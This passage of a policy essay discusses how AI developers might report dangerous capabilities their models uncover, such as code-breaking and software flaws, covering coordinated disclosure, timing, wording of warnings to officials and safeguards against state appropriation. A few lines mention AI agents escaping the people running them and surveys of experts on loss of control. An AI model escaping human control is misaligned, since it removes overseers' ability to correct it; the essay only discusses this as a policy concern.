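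The table doesn't show that state control was inevitable either. States took over fission, nerve agents and germ weapons, but the NSA failed to keep strong encryption from the public, and the United States later gave up its germ weapons. A technology's power doesn't fully explain these differences. Much also depends on whether officials can physically guard the technology, and they can guard only part of advanced AI. Companies train the most capable models in enormous data centers that a government can find, but anyone who gets hold of a finished model can copy it around the world within hours, as Grogan acknowledges.

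Leung's 2019 thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, gives a more careful argument for expecting state pressure. She studied American aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography to find a common pattern in the politics of technologies with great economic and military value. In a summary of the thesis with the same title, she predicted that AI companies would face tighter laws and more pressure to serve national defense, and that some would willingly sell to the state. Much of this has happened. She based the prediction on the history of those three technologies, several years before AI developers' warnings of extinction became front-page news. A good deal of the pressure on AI companies in 2026 would therefore probably have come without those warnings.

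The evidence is strong that states look for military advantage whether or not anyone warns them. Moderate evidence suggests that expected advantage affects whether a state takes control or shows restraint more than the wording of a warning does. Estimates of how many months any particular warning saved deserve little confidence.

The evidence is weakest for the situation AI developers face, in which they ask for restraint on a technology that the state wants but does not yet own. When Niels Bohr and Leo Szilard asked for limits on the bomb, the Army already controlled it, so their pleas could not have caused the takeover. Joshua Lederberg's 1970 appeal against germ weapons does not seem to have influenced the Soviet program. AI is therefore the only real test of this situation among the twelve cases, and governments are still responding to it.

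## How should AI developers report dangerous capabilities?

A company that discovers a dangerous capability in its own model must decide whom to tell, when, how much to explain and what to ask for, long before historians know which warnings work. History and a few experiments help with some of these choices, but much of the advice rests on judgement.

### Whom to tell

The people who can fix a problem should usually hear about it first. If a model finds a flaw in a web server, the programmers who maintain the server can repair it, while a government department can only urge them to. Anthropic followed this reasoning with Project Glasswing, whose partners at first had to keep their findings inside the program. Quartz (2026) reported that in May the company let them share findings with regulators, software maintainers and the public, provided they did so responsibly. The Next Web's *Project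 Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* says regulators had pressed for this in private because the closed program left out most bank supervisors.

Telling defenders first has two weaknesses. Every extra person who knows about a flaw could leak it, and the state can cut off the defenders' access. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a digest on vulnerability disclosure, pointed out that the June export order came three days after Anthropic released Mythos 5 to vetted defenders.

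A civilian agency such as NIST is a natural first contact in government because it can speak publicly and has no intelligence operations to equip. But civilian officials don't always resist pressure. In the 1970s NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, accepted the 56-bit key length that the NSA wanted for the Data Encryption Standard.

An intelligence agency may understand the danger best and may know whether a rival is already exploiting it, but it also has a reason to leave the flaw unfixed. A company could send both agencies the same written report on the same day, so that neither controls what the rest of the government hears. This is a judgement based only on indirect evidence. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that US agencies write about AI's dangers in different ways, but nobody has shown that the first agency to hear a warning determines the response.

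When a developer finds a dangerous ability in its model, rival companies need to know because their own models might have it too. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argued that developers should tell one another about significant risks and ways to reduce them. A rival could then test its models and copy the safeguards. But it could also learn which dangerous abilities are possible to build, so it seems wise to share the test and the safeguard but not the training method.

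Citizens of other countries depend on the same software and codes, but US export rules may cover technical details, and a company that sends those details abroad without permission could be prosecuted. The company can more safely tell an allied government which systems to replace.

The public has to know eventually, because millions of organizations may need to act. But after the disclosures about encryption in December 2026, conflicting warnings rattled markets for a week before the administration and the companies coordinated their statements, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). In July, by contrast, Anthropic had said in the opening summary of its report on HAWK and AES that the attacks "do not currently affect any production systems". Agreeing with officials on a public statement in advance would avoid some of the confusion, though it would also give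 them a say in what the company tells people.

### How coordinated vulnerability disclosure works

Computer security has a routine that combines several of these choices. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds a flaw privately tells those who can repair it and gives them time before the public learns the details. The CERT Coordination Center has been doing this work since 1988, according to CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD*. CERT/CC divides the process into six steps:

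1. A researcher discovers a flaw.
2. The researcher reports it to the company that makes the software, or to an outside coordinator if necessary.
3. Analysts confirm that the flaw is real and decide how urgent it is.
4. The company develops and tests a fix, ideally a software patch.
5. The public learns about the flaw and the fix.
6. Users install the fix.

Many researchers also set a deadline, so that a company cannot ignore a report forever. For flaws reported from January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* replaces an earlier 90-day limit with shorter ones. The company aims to share details with defenders after 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, or as soon as a patch is out. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. If maintainers do not answer within 15 days, Anthropic will try to bring in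 an outside coordinator. Once a patch exists, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it.

A company can miss its own disclosure deadlines. In June 2026 the security firm VulnCheck complained that Anthropic had still not disclosed ten findings after its own 90-day limit had passed.

AI also finds flaws faster than people can deal with them. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws in free software. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 percent of those. The company had reported 5,087 flaws, some without an outside check, and maintainers had fixed 629. Shorter disclosure deadlines make sense if attackers have similar AI, but they may expose flaws before volunteer programmers have had time to fix them.

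The routine works less well when no single company can supply a fix. An encryption method may be built into millions of products, and replacing it can take years. A 30-day deadline would make the attack public while most people were still exposed, but without a deadline it might never be published.

Coordinated disclosure fits worst when the danger is something the model can do, such as helping someone make a pathogen. It suits flaws that AI finds in other people's software much better. With a dangerous capability, the developer both finds the problem and makes the product, so no outside finder is waiting with a deadline. The developer can add filters or hold back the model, but neither step affects another company's model that gains the same ability a few months later. For these dangers, developers could still borrow the outside coordinator and the deadline for telling the public something.

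### Detail and timing

A report can include the fact that a flaw exists, which systems it affects, how to protect them and how to exploit the flaw. Most defenders need everything except the method of attack. Only the people who must check or repair the flaw need that, and often not all of them do.

Even when a report is vague, people will guess at the details, as Filippo Valsorda did about the NSA's list. Companies should therefore expect clever readers to work out part of a secret, and should get the fix installed before they do. Companies should also leave out of public warnings any claim that an attack is cheap or easy, since claims like that interested al-Qaeda, but officials need that information to judge how urgent the danger is.

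A company can sometimes prove a flaw without revealing the method. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys and signs messages. The company could even keep the code private and prove that the attack works by forging signatures for new public keys and messages sent by an outside expert.

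Experts can't test a partial result like the faster attack on shortened AES by running it, because it still takes far too long. They have to check the argument itself. A computer-checked proof can help, but people must still confirm that the theorem matches the company's claim.

A company can publish a hash of a document to show later what it knew and when. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from the document, and it changes if anyone alters the document. Anthropic publishes hashes for software flaws it has reported or plans to report. When it releases the details, anyone can check that they match the hashes. Hashes would have let outsiders confirm later that OpenAI and Anthropic's code-breaking findings existed by a certain date.

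A company should immediately report a confirmed flaw to defenders who can do something about it. The case for speaking early is harder to make when the danger is only a forecast. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria could do so years before anyone could build them, but AI developers may have only months.

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposed deciding in advance what would trigger a report. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case" arguing, with evidence, that the model does not pose an unacceptable danger. The developer might claim, for example, that the model cannot help someone without security expertise find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakened such a claim would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within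 24 hours.

That would make it harder for a company to time a warning around a product launch or a share sale. But Ortega's plan covers models already public, and the recent code-breaking discoveries came from unreleased ones. He accepts that developers could in principle write similar cases for models they use only internally. The agency could also investigate the model and order all relevant developers to improve their security. This would give the state a lot of control, though he modeled it on existing rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous germs.

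### What to ask for

If a warning contains no request, officials have to decide how to respond. In the clearest cases of state appropriation, nobody had asked for limits. This is only weak evidence that asking helps, because Niels Bohr and Leo Szilard asked for limits and didn't get them.

A narrow request is probably safer than a broad one. An agency asked to "appoint someone to coordinate the replacement of this code by March" knows what to do and when the job is finished, whereas "treat this as a national priority" could justify almost anything. A company can also ask the government to use the company's findings only for defense. Officials may refuse, or agree and then break their word, but someone will at least have asked the state to limit itself. This advice rests on judgement.

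### Power, control, defense and rivals

Companies often stress that their model can do things no other model can. Officials can check this claim, and it gets their attention. But it also makes the model more attractive to own, and that appeal can outweigh the fear of disaster, as in the earlier worked illustration.

A warning that even the owner might lose control of a capability gives the owner a reason to hold back, but officials find such a warning harder to test. Developers can also honestly give it about only some capabilities. An AI agent may escape the people running it, but a secret way to break codes does what its owner wants. Calling that method uncontrollable would be false, and an intelligence agency would know it.

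A defensive message focuses on what to repair. In August 2026, a group of companies including OpenAI and Anthropic published an open letter about AI and cyberattacks. The signatories expected attacks to become more frequent and complex, but also said that AI was giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Repairs make an attack less useful, which gives a state less reason to keep it for itself. For example, once banks have replaced a code, a way of breaking it is useful mainly for reading old messages. Using the word "defense" is not enough, though, because American and Canadian scientists used it when they proposed research that led to germ weapons. Developers should specify what needs fixing and who can fix it.

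Talking about a rival's lead may be the quickest way to get action, but that action may be the opposite of caution. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America said in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and AI companies deliberately use national security language to avoid regulation, and quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that the way to beat China is not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

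Leaving out rivals can mislead people too, because another country's researchers may well find the same flaw. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes the two companies' reminder that "American labs are not the only research labs". The companies were explaining why everyone should change codes sooner. The same fact could have supported a race to build better attacks, so the request a company attaches to it matters a good deal.

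### What experiments show about wording

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, comes closest to testing these messages on the public. Everyone read that an AI arms race with China was beginning, and some also read one of three short news articles. In the first, a national security official said the United States must stay ahead. In the second, Elon Musk warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning and added a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of everyone.

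Only the Musk article clearly changed opinions. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* found that it reduced support for more military AI spending by 27 percent. The appeals to the nation and to humanity had little effect. A concrete shared danger may persuade people better than an appeal to common humanity. But the speakers also differed, and some readers may have trusted Musk more. People answered right after reading, years before ChatGPT, so the effect might not last, and it might be different now.

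*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, found that people who saw AI as riskier were more likely to support military AI, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. These people may have wanted their own country to have a dangerous technology that others would also have, or they may have called AI risky because they thought it was important. The survey did not compare different warnings, so it cannot show that warnings increase support for military AI.

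In October 2025, advocates who wanted to mobilize the public tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, who picked the most and least compelling of four at a time (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about human extinction did worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest people. This method only ranks messages against one another, so an extinction message could come last and still persuade many people. A message that gets people to sign a petition may also do little to make an agency careful.

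Voters may want an AI race with China less than politicians assume. Most voters in an April 2026 poll said they would rather have stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Respondents had to choose between two options, and they might answer differently after hearing a president argue for one of them.

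Researchers have run at least one experiment on elected officials, described in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024). In late 2021, they worked with a think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. Some emails were about competition with China, and others were about ethical problems, such as a man whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Legislators who received a story engaged 30 percent more than those who received only basic information about the think tank. Emails about competition and ethics worked equally well. But the researchers counted clicks and webinar sign-ups, not votes, and state legislators do not classify research or run intelligence agencies.

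No published experiment seems to have tested whether the wording of a warning makes national security officials prefer restraint, control or appropriation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports the views of 111 practitioners in mid-2026. Seventy-two percent put misuse by adversaries among their top three threats. A third expected AI to operate irreversibly beyond human control within ten years, and 40 percent put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills ten million people or more by 2050 at 5 percent or higher. A warning about losing control would therefore not sound absurd to such people, though many would probably think about adversaries first. The respondents were not a random sample, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, supported the project.

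### One discovery, two warnings

Suppose a company finds that its unreleased model can forge a common type of digital signature, which banks use to confirm payments and software makers use to show that updates are genuine. The company writes privately to officials. Everything in this example is invented. The first letter is likely to invite appropriation:

> Our newest model has given us a capability that no government is known to have. In nine hours, with $40,000 of computing, it can forge the digital signatures that banks and software companies use worldwide. It succeeded with all 20 keys we tried. A safe replacement exists, but two-thirds of systems have not adopted it and are open to attack. Foreign labs could have the same method within a year. Six of our staff can use it now. We urge the government to move quickly to secure this capability for the United States.

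The second uses the same facts:

> Our newest model has found a flaw in the digital signatures that banks and software companies use worldwide. Anyone with the method could forge a signature in nine hours with $40,000 of computing. The method worked on all 20 keys we tried. We know of no government that has it, but foreign labs could find it within a year. Six of our staff have access. A safe replacement for the signatures exists, but two-thirds of systems still need to adopt it. We ask you to name one official this week to coordinate the replacement, and to use what we tell you only for defense. NIST and two outside cryptographers can verify the flaw by sending us new keys, without seeing our method. We will brief the maintainers of the main affected software on Monday and announce the flaw in 60 days. We will publish the method after one year, unless a panel of outside cryptographers asks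 for a single extension of six months.

The first letter would probably get a faster meeting, which could matter a lot if a hostile state were already forging signatures. But in it the developer describes the flaw as something to own and asks the government to "secure" it. An agency could do that by making the method secret, requiring the six employees to get clearances and leaving the flaw unfixed in other countries. Banks might not learn about the flaw until someone had used it to steal from them.

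The second letter gives the government the same reasons to want the method. Officials could ignore the request about defense, or treat the publication date as a threat and respond with an export order. Briefing the maintainers increases the chance of a leak, and attackers would learn where to look from the announcement after 60 days, while many systems were still exposed. Hospitals with old equipment might not be ready even after 18 months. An unelected private company would also be setting a timetable for the whole world.

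Even with these problems, the second letter looks better in most cases, because it gets repairs started and leaves a record of what the company asked for. This is a judgement, but researchers could test it cheaply by giving former national security officials one of the two letters at random and asking what they would advise a president to do.

### Honesty and other objections

Wording a warning to steer the government can be a form of deception. Even if two letters contain the same facts, their order and emphasis can mislead. If the company knows that a spy agency would value the method and writes in the hope that the agency won't notice, it is trying to deceive the agency. A reasonable test is whether officials would feel misled if they later learned everything the company knew and why it chose its words. A company can pass that test by stating its purpose openly, answering follow-up questions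 truthfully and telling every audience the same thing. If it does, trying to persuade officials to repair a flaw is no more dishonest than any other open argument.

Developers also have a practical reason to be honest, because officials can test a model themselves and find out what a letter left out. Losing officials' trust can hurt a developer, as Anthropic found in its dispute with the Pentagon.

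Another objection is that an elected government is entitled to know about dangers to its citizens. That is true, and a company that hides a danger is making a decision for everybody. But a secret briefing to an intelligence agency may never reach most elected representatives. Telling congressional committees and civilian agencies also informs the government. Critics could still say that a company that chooses whom to tell first is using power that belongs to the public. They have a point, and the best remedy would be a law that specifies who receives the warnings.

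Some developers might prefer to say nothing, but if the first one to find a flaw in a code keeps quiet, the public stays exposed to whoever finds it next. Several AI companies could find the same flaw within months. Silence may have helped to keep a bomb from the Nazis, but few other people in Germany could have done the physicists' work. Silence is easier to justify when there is no defense against an idea and nobody else is close to having it. Even then, its discoverers should ask a few trusted experts to check their reasoning, because they may be wrong about how dangerous it is.

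People may also dismiss a company's warning about its own product as marketing, or suspect the company of seeking rules that hurt its competitors. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on AI escaping human control and found many bold claims with little support. They compare such scenarios to hype and think the scenarios distract regulators from present harms. They collected the papers in September 2024, almost two years before the Hugging Face break-in, and studied academic arguments rather than demonstrations. But their suspicion is fair when outsiders can't check a claim. A company can answer it by letting independent experts test the claim and by accepting a real cost, such as delaying a profitable model.

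### Safeguards to settle beforehand

A company and a government can agree on rules more easily before a discovery, when neither knows who would gain from them.

Outside evaluators could confirm that a capability is dangerous and notice if the company or the state misused it. They need the right to publish their findings, except for details that would help an attacker, and a fixed limit on how long publication can be delayed. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes placing government auditors inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. These auditors would help officials learn about dangers sooner, but they would be less useful for telling the public what officials then did, so independent evaluators would still be necessary.

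Employees may notice a danger that their managers would rather not report. Wasil and colleagues imagined a company whose worried staff did not know whom in government to contact. They recommended regular interviews with employees and a hotline run by people trained to recognize AI emergencies. A 2025 California law bars large AI developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities. This protection is weaker once the work is classified, because an employee who tells a reporter could go to prison. Staff should know how to contact Congress lawfully before accepting a security clearance.

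U.S. law places some limits on seizure. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for private property it takes. But Congress could authorize a seizure, and neither rule clearly stops an agency from using a method that a company voluntarily explained to it.

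A law could limit how the government uses such reports. Aviation has a modest precedent. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally cannot use the reports to punish them. An AI law could send reports to a neutral body and forbid intelligence agencies to exploit a reported flaw until people have had time to fix it. The aviation system has worked for decades, but an intelligence agency would give up much more than a regulator does by not fining a pilot, and outsiders would struggle to check whether the agency had complied.

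Developers could also notify allied governments at the same time as their own. People in those countries could start repairs sooner, and no single government could secretly leave the flaw open for its own use. But allied spies could exploit the flaw too, and a developer that contacted foreign governments without permission might face the same suspicion Bohr faced in 1944. It would be safer to agree in advance with the home government on which allies to notify and what to tell them. The notice could name the affected systems and the fix but leave out how to exploit the flaw.
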